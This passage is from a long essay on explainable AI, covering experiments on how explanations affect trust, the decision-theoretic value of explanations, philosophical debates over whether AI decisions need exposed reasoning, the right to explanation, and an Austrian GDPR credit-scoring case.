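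People reported relying on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Trust in wrong answers tended to increase most when the explanation had citations or statistics and a neutral tone, a style that a careful expert would also use.

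This result is worrying for anyone who hopes people can detect a bad explanation by reading it closely. It is somewhat less worrying than it looks because 4.5 is only just above the middle of the scale, so people weren't very confident in either kind of answer. Also, Fan and colleagues measured stated trust, and people don't always act on an answer they say they trust.

### Explaining a ruling to the person who lost

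The people in these experiments were using an AI's advice. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin instead asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants got an explanation of how the AI worked, some got one of how it reached its recommendation, and the rest got neither. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results.

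On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it reached its recommendation. Feeling respected was the strongest of the factors linking explanations to trust.

This may be good news for courts, as the release presents it, but the release reports no measure of whether the ruling was right. An explanation that persuades people to accept a ruling saves them a pointless appeal if the ruling was right, but harms them if it was wrong. The study would be much more informative if half of the participants had lost because of an error that the explanation gave them a fair chance to notice.

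*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, has a similar limit, because it measures how fair a procedure seems. In its two experiments, people saw AI judges as less fair than human ones, and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret reduced the gap. A review of AI in the justice system, the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), found that evaluations cover efficiency and task performance well but fairness, comprehension and procedural legitimacy too little. Measuring trust doesn't show whether people understand a ruling, since they can trust one they have misunderstood.

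### What is the most an explanation could achieve?

When an experiment finds that an explanation didn't help, the explanation may be bad, or there may have been nothing for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart. Researchers must first state the decision, including the possible actions, the facts that determine which action is best, and a score for each outcome. They then calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from information about individual cases:

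$$R_{\varnothing} = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)], \qquad R_X = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid X]\Bigr], \qquad \text{value} = R_X - R_{\varnothing}$$

Here *a* is an action, *s* is the unknown fact (such as whether the applicant will default), *u* is the score and *X* is the information in the file. *R*∅ is the best average score for someone who treats every case alike, and *R*ₓ is the best average score for someone who makes perfect use of each file.

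In the bank's earlier figures, 100 of 1,000 applicants would default. Of those 100, 40 have a late payment, as do 90 of the other 900. The example assumes that the bank earns £100 from each borrower who repays, loses £500 on each who defaults, and knows only each applicant's payment record. The totals for 1,000 applicants are as follows.

| How the bank decides | Profit |
|---|---|
| Lends to everyone | £40,000 |
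| Officers without an explanation, who overlook half of the late payments | £45,500 |
| Officers with an explanation, who overlook a fifth of them | £48,800 |
| Refuses everyone with a late payment | £51,000 |

Perfect use of the payment record is worth £11,000, the difference between the top and bottom rows. Officers already gain half of that, so an explanation could add at most £5,500. This explanation adds £3,300, or 60% of that maximum. But if a default cost the bank only £200, the bank would make money even on late payers. The record would then never change the best decision, so no explanation of it could raise profits, however faithful or convincing.

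Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the file and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation that software computes from those two things, because it adds no information about the applicant. Such an explanation can help real officers only because they overlook or misread what they already have. The proof doesn't cover explanations that bring in new information about the case, such as a document from outside the file.

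They applied their method to two older experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer and book reviews, explanations made little difference to how well people judged the reviews. The new analysis suggests this was because the explanations offered hardly any information beyond what people could already work out. In the other experiment, people were poor at judging whether hotel reviews were fake, so there was much more room for improvement. Highlighting the words LIME picked out raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar past reviews raised it by 8.

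But highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights can't have taught anyone how the model worked. A likely explanation is that they made people more willing to follow an AI that was usually right, though they may also have made people read more carefully. The method measures how much decisions improved, but it takes a separate test to find out whether people understood the model better or just followed it more often.

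A reader raises a deeper objection in Jessica Hullman's blog post about the proposal, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* Suppose an AI adviser correctly predicts that a student will regret studying physics, and explains that the physics department mistreats women. Some students might enrol out of indignation. By the adviser's measure of regret, the explanation made their decisions worse, but they also learned from it something they cared about that the measure left out. Hullman agrees that an account of explanation should cover cases where the decision problem may be wrong. The loan example has the same weakness, because the bank measures a good decision by profit and an applicant might reasonably want fairness to count too.

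### Features, evidence and reasons compared

The three kinds of explanation do well and badly on different standards.

| Kind of explanation | Faithful if | Convincing when | Effect on people's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | The numbers match how the output responds to the inputs, for the question asked | The listed features are ones people expect to matter | No gain for fraud analysts; a clear gain for students looking for a blatant fault in a wolf classifier |
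| Evidence | The system actually used the document it cites | It contains statistics or comes from a familiar source | People often follow fewer of the AI's mistakes, but overall accuracy doesn't reliably improve |
| Reasons in a model's own words | The stated considerations affected the output in the way the text implies | The text is fluent, neutral and full of citations | People agree with the AI more, even when they have information it lacks |

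The last column mostly comes from separate experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems, so we can't use it to rank the three kinds of explanation. For example, Bansal and colleagues used highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions, so any difference between those results could be due to the questions rather than the kind of explanation.

A few studies directly compare different kinds of help. In the paper-matching task that Chen and Talwalkar describe, one group saw similar passages from the submission and the reviewer's profile. This group did better than the groups shown feature explanations or only the model's score, even though the passages were evidence about the match and didn't explain the model. With the hotel reviews, highlighted words and similar past reviews helped about equally. In the fact-checking study with ChatGPT, written arguments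 for both sides worked no better than the passages the model had retrieved. Warren and colleagues' experiment doesn't allow such a comparison, because everyone in it could open the documents.

Evidence therefore has the best record in these direct comparisons, though not by much. None of them tests a feature list against a model's written reasons on the same decisions, or all three kinds together. A bank could test all three by giving four groups of officers the same recommendations, each group with a different addition (features, evidence, written reasons or nothing), and counting how many wrong recommendations each group caught.

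The result would depend heavily on which mistakes the bank put in. If the model had refused someone because of another customer's late payment, an officer would see the mistake at once in the payment record, while a feature list might show only "late payment +30". If the model had relied too much on postcodes, the feature list would be the most likely to show it. If it had overlooked two loans the applicant repaid, an officer might notice that the written reasons never mentioned them. A test that used only mixed-up files would favour evidence, and would be a poor guide for a bank whose model actually relied too much on postcodes.

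## Must an explanation expose the underlying reasoning before a decision can be trusted?

A bank that can't get a faithful explanation from its model still has to decide whether to use the model. Some philosophers think nobody should rely on an important decision without access to the reasoning behind it. Others reply that people trust medicines, doctors and courts with much less access than that. The two sides disagree partly because they often mean different things by "trust".

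### Trust in what?

An applicant who trusts a loan refusal believes the bank got this decision right. A loan officer who trusts the bank's program expects it to be right about future applications too. Someone who trusts the bank expects it to test its program, correct mistakes and take complaints seriously, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

Any of these can be reasonable without the others. Suppose the program refuses everyone from a flagged postcode, and one of them lost their job last week and couldn't have repaid. That refusal was right, but it gives the officer no grounds for trusting the program tomorrow. A program that is right on 95% of files deserves some trust tomorrow even if it was wrong today. And a careful bank can reasonably buy a bad program if its own tests haven't yet shown the problem.

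An officer can often judge a single refusal by looking into the applicant's circumstances, without examining the program. Predicting the program's future decisions is much harder without knowing what it responds to. Trust in the bank depends mostly on what its staff do, and an account of one decision reveals little about that. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that governments should justify whole decision systems, including how they distribute benefits and burdens, by standards that the public can debate. In 2025 the US State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and revoked a reported 1,400 visas in about six weeks. A list of the phrases that the tool looks for might help a student work out why it flagged them, but it wouldn't show whether the government should be screening students this way at all.

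### Models that people can read

The most direct way to expose a model's reasoning is to use a model simple enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should do this in high-stakes cases instead of explaining black boxes. Her argument is roughly that a post hoc explanation only approximates the model, so it can be wrong about why the model decided as it did, and that people shouldn't have to rely on an approximation in such cases if they could read the model itself.

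Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu oppose a general demand for explanations, but in *Justifiability and AI* they favour readable models for critical decisions where such models exist. They point out that with images or free text there may be no simple model that works as well. The loss of accuracy from using a readable model is less certain than people often assume. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites several studies that looked for a consistent trade-off between accuracy and explainability and didn't find one.

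Rudin's advice therefore looks good for a bank that decides from a short table of facts, but it doesn't help a hospital whose best cancer detector is a deep network.

### Herbert and April

Baum and colleagues use a disagreement over hiring to argue that an explanation should expose the underlying reasoning. Herbert, a human resources manager, has to pick candidates for an important job. He reads the applications himself and puts April, a Black woman, in his top three. She has excellent grades from Yale and more relevant experience than most, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to pick her. The company's hiring system then recommends three other people and puts April somewhere in the top ten.

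A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system, but Herbert knows that systems like this can have hidden faults. The system may be biased against women of colour, or it may have detected a pattern he missed, such as that people with April's combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. He should keep her on the list if the system is biased, and perhaps drop her if it is right about people leaving. Without knowing the system's reasons, he can't tell which is the case.

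The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing in making it. For Herbert, that includes whether rejecting April means discriminating against her.
2. When the system disagrees with Herbert and his own reasons aren't conclusive, he can't know this without an explanation of its recommendation.
3. So without an explanation, Herbert isn't responsible for wronging April if he follows a biased recommendation, and it may be that nobody is.

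Baum and colleagues add that Herbert shouldn't use the system only when it agrees with him. The system can improve his decisions only if it sometimes changes his mind.

One reply is that Herbert could go by past results. Suppose that out of 100 earlier candidates, Herbert judged 80 correctly and the system 90, and that both were right about 75. Then Herbert alone was right about 5 and the system alone about 15. The system was right in three quarters of the 20 cases where they disagreed, so it would hardly be arbitrary for Herbert to defer to it.

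Baum and colleagues accept this where such a record exists, but note that the two records may be equally good and that it is hard to tell whether a past hiring decision was correct. A company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. Even a good record only shows Herbert which decision is more likely to be right. If he always defers, he will decide wrongly in the 5 cases where his own judgment was right, and he won't learn whether April's case is one of them.

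The story is less convincing as an argument for stated reasons in particular. A biased system might never mention race, and might cite April's college, hobbies and postcode instead. Baum and colleagues say that these reasons should make Herbert suspicious, and that he could then check how the system rates candidates with similar profiles. But the check would be what reveals the bias, and Herbert could run it without an explanation if he knew what to vary, so the explanation is mainly useful here for telling him where to look.

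### Grounds that others can examine

The philosopher of science Inkeri Koskinen makes a similar argument about research. Scientists constantly rely on results that they can't check for themselves. On her view, as Peters sets it out, this is reasonable only if somebody can take responsibility for a result by describing its basis on request. Nobody can do that for a result that an opaque system produced by sorting a huge set of data, so on this view scientists have no rational grounds for trusting science that depends on such systems.

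Peters thinks this argument would also rule out trusting scientists, because their minds are opaque too. He describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to plaques in a particular region and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that her past diagnoses have been highly accurate. Her colleagues accept this without an account of what went on in her brain. If that is enough for them to trust her, an AI system could in principle offer the same things, using a saliency map to point to the relevant region.

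This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete transparency. But when the radiologist points to plaques, she gives her colleagues a reason, because they already know what plaques have to do with Alzheimer's. If a highlighted patch means nothing to a doctor, the highlighting shows only that the patch affected the decision.

Peters asks for more than accuracy. He wants developers to work with scientists, monitor their systems and use several methods to check which features matter. Agreement between LIME and SHAP proves little. Covering up the features they highlight is a better check because it tests the model itself. He also suggests that trust should come in degrees, which seems sensible, since a researcher can use an opaque system's results to choose the next experiment without putting them in a textbook.

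The political philosopher Jocelyn Maclure bases the demand for explanations on public reason, which *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* describes as the idea that laws and institutions must be justifiable to everyone from some common point of view, despite their deep disagreements. Maclure argues that decisions affecting people's vital interests are legitimate only if the reasons for them are public and open to scrutiny, and that nobody can scrutinise the reasons for an unexplainable decision. Maclure concludes that organisations should have to show that they can explain and justify the automated decisions they make about people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

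Maclure answers the point about opaque minds by arguing that individual judges and doctors are fallible and sometimes can't explain their decisions, but their institutions make up for this with hearings, written judgments and reviews. Maclure thinks opaque AI has nothing comparable.

*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2023) argues that public reason requires good reasons for *permitting* a medical AI tool, but that these needn't include an account of how the tool reaches each output. Before a doctor can use a new tool, it may have to pass clinical trials, ethics boards, a safety review and a cost assessment, and the same kinds of institutions already approve drugs that nobody fully understands. Da Silva imagines a tool that keeps meeting high standards in very different populations, although a SHAP analysis gives a bizarre picture of what it relies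 on. He would investigate the oddity and keep using the tool.

Da Silva's reply is persuasive about well-tested medical tools, and he defends opaque AI mainly where the risks are fairly low. His argument is harder to apply to banks, which can often start using a lending model without anything like a clinical trial. A rejected borrower may also find that the next bank uses the same model, whereas a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis can usually ask another doctor to examine them.

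### Trusting what works

The most popular argument against requiring AI systems to expose their reasoning also comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by choosing treatments that made sense in theory. London concludes that doctors should judge AI systems, like drugs, by how well they perform in careful tests.

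In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) objects that a treatment isn't a decision. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still explain why this patient should take it, by citing the patient's symptoms and the trials. An AI system that makes the diagnosis takes over the part of the job that doctors do explain. London could answer that "it worked for similar patients" is an appeal to a track record. That's true, but the doctor also has to say what makes the patients similar, and another doctor can dispute that.

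Scott Robbins, another philosopher, thinks that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who or what made it. A decision with little at stake may need none. People don't mind, for example, that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can't explain its moves. Robbins argues that in high-stakes cases, people can judge an explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know that, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

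An explanation doesn't necessarily have to expose the underlying reasoning before a decision can be trusted. Buijsman notes that people can recognise a cat, or tell a good driver from a bad one, without being able to write down rules for doing so. Babic and colleagues describe a law school that is sure only college grades and admission test scores should count, but doesn't know which combination of them picks out the best students. The school could use machine learning to find the weights and still object if an explanation mentioned any other factor.

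Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offer a more general theory of why a good record is enough. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, even if the believer can't explain how. They also ask whether the method makes sense given what experts know, so a high test score alone isn't sufficient. Buijsman explains that a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard however well it scored, because facial structure isn't a reliable sign of criminality.

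The requirement is sensible, but it brings back some need to expose the underlying reasoning. Everyone knows what the face system relies on, because faces are its only input. If a network reads a 200-page loan file, experts can't say whether it relies on sensible signs until someone finds out which signs it uses.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools can't help, because people would need a further explanation to show that the tool is right, and so on forever. Buijsman replies that the regress can stop early, because for some explanations, such as counterfactuals, simply rerunning the program would reveal any mistake about how it behaves.

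### Good reasons instead of true causes

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu defend the most developed alternative to requiring that a model's reasoning be exposed. They argue that an explanation of a decision has to give the motivating reason for it, which current methods are supposed to do but can't. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can work out without examining the model's internals. They conclude that a model deserves trust if it is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it. Their argument relies largely on four examples.

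People have trusted paracetamol for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them, although researchers still don't fully understand how the drug works. If the public came to believe that the drug regulator had no interest in patients' safety, its approval would lose much of its value. The example is good evidence that people can reasonably trust something without understanding it, provided that someone has tested it and they have grounds for trusting the testers.

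Babic and colleagues use the example of a red sports car to argue that understanding an algorithm isn't enough for trust. In their example, a simple, readable algorithm for allocating donor organs weighs all the right factors, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who understood it would trust it less. Babic and colleagues are right about that, but the example is a better argument for exposing the reasoning. People found out about the sports car rule because they could read the algorithm. If it had been a black box with good overall results, and few patients drove red sports cars, everyone might have gone on trusting it.

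In American federal courts, an appeal judge reviewing a trial judge's decision normally takes the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the written reasons are sound. If the trial judge is a former prosecutor, the appeal judge may suspect a tendency to favour the police, but that makes no difference because the question is whether the ruling is justified, not what really motivated it.

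Babic and colleagues allow one exception, for evidence that the judge took a bribe. This is hard to reconcile with their view, because a corrupt judge can write a flawless opinion. If sound reasons were all that mattered, the bribe would be irrelevant. It presumably matters because the judge might have ruled the same way whatever the evidence was. A milder bias can cause a similar problem. If the former prosecutor believed the police witnesses too readily, the appeal judge accepts facts that already reflect that bias.

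In the kidney example, an algorithm has ranked Tom 57th in a queue of 100 patients. Tom and the other 49 Black patients are in their twenties and otherwise healthy, but the algorithm has put them all behind 50 white patients who are in their fifties and in poor health. Tom wants to know why. A LIME or SHAP explanation would give him some numbers, but Babic and colleagues think he needs a moral argument about his need for a kidney, his chance of a successful transplant and what is fair to everyone else. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this queue. A lottery could have produced it fairly, in a sense. They think a lottery might be acceptable for urgently distributing scarce vaccines, but would usually be the wrong way to allocate kidneys.

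We can see that something is wrong with this queue without looking inside the algorithm. But suppose the case were less extreme, and Tom's health alone could justify his place. Babic and colleagues suggest that we may want race never to enter the decision, whatever the consequences. A justification that mentions only Tom's health could be sound even if his race moved him down the queue. To enforce the rule that Babic and colleagues suggest, somebody would have to find out what influences the algorithm.

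Another of their examples raises the same problem. A hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may be acceptable if the white patients really are sicker, but not if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. In this case, justifying the policy depends on knowing why the system ranks people as it does.

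### The next applicant

Babic and colleagues accept that we ask about people's motives partly to decide whether to trust them in future. They reply that machines have no readily discernible motives and are "only useful or not useful". But a program without motives can still rely on the wrong thing, and may do so again.

Suppose the bank's network refuses the applicant because of the postcode. A reviewer finds the late payment and high debt in the file and writes an excellent justification for the refusal. The network then refuses another applicant from the same postcode, who has no debt and a perfect record. The first refusal was defensible and its justification was true, but the reviewer could not have predicted the second refusal from either.

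Babic and colleagues could answer that the second refusal has no good justification, so a reviewer would reject it. That works if someone reviews every case, but they suggest that for many decisions people should have to apply for a justification. Most files are also less clear than these two, and a reviewer who wants to defend a refusal can usually find something in a long enough file to support it. *Explainability Through Systematicity* warns against an AI that tells people "If you don't like my principles, I have others", and argues that justifications should rest on a consistent and economical set of principles. A bank could test for consistency by checking whether it approved other people with the same late payment and debt.

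A good track record has a similar weakness, since it comes from past conditions. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. No number of safe miles in daylight would have revealed this. Likewise, a lending model trained while house prices were rising might learn that homeowners can safely carry a lot of debt. Its record would look excellent until prices fell. Someone who knew what the model relied on would have a better idea of when to stop trusting it.

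Even a reliable model may not lead to reliable decisions once people are involved. Buijsman makes this the main objection to judging AI by its accuracy. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they usually stuck to their own answer when it disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

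These results show that a bank should measure how well its officers and its model do together. They give less clear support for exposing the model's reasoning. Buijsman admits that lists of influential features have mostly failed to help, and suggests this is because they don't give people a real understanding of the system. That may be right, but it makes the claim that real explanations would help rather difficult to test. He accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these problems, it can't be faulted on those grounds.

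Sometimes the alternative to an unexplained decision is no decision or a much worse one. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, found a group of papers in which the need for explanations depends on the situation. For example, a region with very few specialists might reasonably accept an opaque system that a well-staffed hospital would reject.

### Do machines face a higher standard than people?

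Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue for holding machines to the same standard as people. They worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so demand too much of AI, when people's stated reasons are often as unreliable as those in the stocking experiment.

An article in The Psychologist describes research that reaches a similar conclusion. The researchers warn that it could harm society to demand more transparency from inscrutable but accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom we only think we understand. The article supports this view, but adds that someone first has to show that the algorithm is more accurate, which takes clear evidence in hiring, healthcare and punishment.

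Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misread the plane's angle, and the automatic stability system pushed the nose down. Engineers most needed to know that the design relied so heavily on one sensor, which an explanation that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would leave out.

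In later work, Zerilli already accepts that engineers have to look inside a system to repair it, so the two sides differ little over the crash. Günther and Kasirzadeh have a stronger argument from responsibility. People design algorithms and can change them, whereas nobody designed the loan officer's brain. An algorithm's workings are also often easier to describe than a brain's. If algorithms can reasonably be made more transparent, they see no reason to settle for the human level. They also mention, but don't develop, the point that people have a right to privacy that machines lack.

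Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people may be as opaque as AI, but argues that their opacity is safer. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so people have long experience of how those minds go wrong. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill worries that an AI could "take our racism and run with it", discriminating in ways that nobody thinks to look for. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that knowing social norms often lets us understand human decisions even when the people who made them can't explain them.

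Hill probably exaggerates how uniform people are, since two officers at the same bank can have different prejudices. But this variety gives applicants some protection, because someone who meets a prejudiced officer may do better with a colleague. One program can repeat the same mistake on every file in the country, which is a good reason to examine it more thoroughly than any one officer. The same reason would apply to an officer who decided every loan.

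### A proof and a loan

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled a famous mathematical question, the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves anything out of it. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector alone. The paper constructs an operator that has none. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

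People can trust a model's formal proof without knowing how the model found it. A proof checker needs no information about the model to verify that each line follows from what came before. If the model had hit on the idea by luck, or had written a misleading chain of thought along the way, the result would still be true. People do have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question. One correct proof doesn't guarantee that the model's next proof will be correct, but people can check that one as well.

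A loan refusal differs from a proof, even if the bank writes out its argument line by line. The argument starts from facts about the world, which may be wrong. The late payment, for example, may belong to another customer. The argument also ends in a probability. In the earlier figures, more than two thirds of borrowers with a late payment repaid, and once the bank refuses, it never finds out whether this applicant would have. New information, such as the two larger loans the applicant has since repaid, can overturn a reasonable refusal, whereas it can't invalidate a valid proof. And no proof checker can determine whether it is fair to count a postcode.

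A bank that refuses someone a loan because of their race wrongs that person, even if their debts would have justified the refusal, whereas a mathematician who finds a correct proof for a silly reason wrongs nobody. How the bank decided is part of what the applicant can complain about, so a justification that ignores it can't fully answer the complaint.

A bank might be able to use an opaque model only to approve loans, and leave every refusal to its staff. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system scores each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. Employees decide the rest without the system's help, and are told only that these are complicated cases. When an employee rejects a claim, the reasons are the employee's own, and the customer can ask about them.

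The network's reasoning still matters under this clever arrangement. Officers may guess that the network flagged every file they see as doubtful. If the network quickly approves applicants from some postcodes and sends similar ones from elsewhere to a slower, stricter review, it still treats them differently. The insurer regularly checks the claims its system pays. The bank would need to do the same with its approvals, and compare them with the files the network passed to its officers.

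## What explanation is owed to a person an AI system decides about?

A bank may check its model carefully and still send the person it refuses a one-line letter. A right to explanation would let that person demand more, and whoever made the decision would have to explain it. Philosophers disagree about whether people have such a right, and the laws that come closest to granting one have different requirements.

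### Planning and complaining

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K., and he is executed a year later without ever learning the charge. He doesn't know the rules, so he can't obey them or show that anyone has misapplied them. Vredenburgh sees a milder version of this problem in Washington, D.C., where the school system fired teachers with the help of a complex, secret model, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why.

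In her terms, these people lack informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends partly on accountability. A person has little reason to spend two years paying off a debt to qualify for a loan if somebody else's late payment could get the next application rejected too, with no way to correct the mistake.

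Vredenburgh thinks people have a right to an explanation only from institutions that have power over them and that they can't reasonably avoid, either because the institution can coerce them or because it distributes something they need on fair terms, such as credit. The right must also be valuable enough to justify the burden it puts on the institution.

Vredenburgh distinguishes explanations that give the decider's motivating reasons, causes, or normative reasons. People who want to plan need causes, meaning the rule and what generally helps someone to satisfy it. People who want to complain, or to influence the rule, need to know the rule and the main normative reasons for it. Vredenburgh thinks they can usually do without the motivating reasons. To decide whether people had claimed too much in benefits, the Australian government once used a program that spread each person's yearly income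 evenly over the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work, whose income varied. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong without a detailed account of their own case.

Evidence of a mistake may not be enough for a person who can't interpret it. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it, because they couldn't tell what the test was supposed to measure or whether it was a good measure.

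The example shows the value of help from a lawyer in the family at least as clearly as it shows the value of an explanation. Vredenburgh largely accepts this. She thinks institutions need only describe their rules at a high level, since tailoring an explanation to every decision would cost too much, but that people should have free experts and advocates to help them use the description. An expert or advocate who sees hundreds of files can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

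The high-level description is the weaker part of the proposal, because an advocate who knew only that the scorecard refuses anyone with both a late payment and high debt would never ask about the postcode. When a high-stakes decision imposes harm or withholds something people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would forbid an opaque procedure that left people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. She seems to count credit as an entitlement, so her view could require some banks to give up their best-performing model.

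### What if nobody can give the reasons?

Elanor Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) accepts most of the case for wanting explanations. They would help people check decisions for fairness, pursue their own goals, and see whether a system harms society more widely. But Taylor doubts whether anyone can supply the explanations these aims require.

The argument begins with difference makers, the factors without which a decision would have gone another way. Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage and says the applicant's lack of long-term loan history made the difference. This is useful to someone who wants to reapply. But the lender might count loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or merely because it correlates with wealth. To judge whether the refusal was fair, a person needs to know which of these is the reason behind the difference maker.

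Taylor raises three problems for a right to such explanations:

1. It may be impossible to identify the difference makers in a very complex system.
2. An automated system may have no reasons to report. Taylor compares asking it for them with asking a cloud to explain why it rained.
3. Even where explanations are available, a right to them would demand far more openness than banks, hospitals or governments have ever had to provide.

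If Taylor is right, a general right to explanation may require something that nobody can provide, and people cannot have a right to the impossible. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich or entrenches racist policies, people can object to that without knowing how it happened. The philosopher Kate Manne similarly treats misogyny as something women face rather than something misogynists feel.

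This would be a loss for the applicant. Suppose people from flagged postcodes make up 30% of a bank's applicants and 60% of those it refuses. Outcome figures would show this disparity, and a regulator could demand changes. But the figures would look much the same even if one applicant's file wrongly contained another customer's late payment. Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect a person's ability to pursue their own goals.

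Taylor's argument is strongest against asking a *program* for its reasons, but the applicant has a claim against the bank. Taylor considers whether a system might have its owner's reasons by proxy, and objects that companies usually keep those reasons secret. This objection is weak because the right to an explanation is meant to make companies disclose them. A better objection is that nobody at the bank may have chosen the factor, since the model may have learned to use it in training. The bank can still be required to say why it is willing to rely on a model that counts loan history, and if it has no answer, the applicant has learned something important. The bank can often find difference makers by changing an input and running the model again.

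*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, whether defenders of such a right base it on a specific bureaucratic decision or on public reason.

### What giving reasons does in law

Courts and government agencies gave reasons for their decisions long before anyone expected explanations of decisions made by software. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four functions of giving reasons.

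Giving reasons improves decisions, because officials who know they must justify themselves tend to slow down and look for an outcome they can defend. It supports due process, the right to a hearing and a challenge, because people can argue better against a decision when they know its grounds, and because written reasons leave a record for an appeal. It also respects people as agents who can understand and criticise what others do to them. It strengthens the decision-maker's authority, since people accept rules and rulings more readily when they are given reasons.

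Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that machine-made explanations for ordinary users serve only the last of these. A model that predicts loan default works the same way whether or not software will later explain its output, and it has no reputation to protect. The usual methods produce clues that an expert must interpret, so they don't give the applicant what the law would call an explanation. It is also unclear whether a machine can show a person respect. But a fluent explanation can make people accept a decision, even a wrong one. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of papers in which interest in explaining how systems work had levelled off or fallen, while interest in explanations that increase trust or persuade people had risen sharply.

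The warning about authority is well founded. In the experiment with imagined court rulings, explanations made people less inclined to appeal, but the results did not show that the rulings deserved to go unchallenged. A bank could similarly reduce complaints by improving the wording of its letters without improving its decisions.

The verdict on due process is too harsh, though. Even a one-line counterfactual can be enough to start a challenge, for example if it cites late payments and the applicant has never paid late. Having to give reasons could also improve decisions by influencing the people who build and buy the model. If the bank had to print "you live in a flagged postcode" in thousands of letters, somebody on its staff would probably ask whether those 10 points were worth keeping. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention such effects but expect them to be small. There seems to be little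 evidence either way.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European judgment arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK demanded this information, and the data protection authority ordered the agency to provide it.

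The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that what the agency had told her wasn't enough. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, although the agency had disclosed nothing further. Oddly, the information CK received showed her as having very good credit.

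A second court, asked to enforce the ruling, appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the answer. The Austrian court then asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

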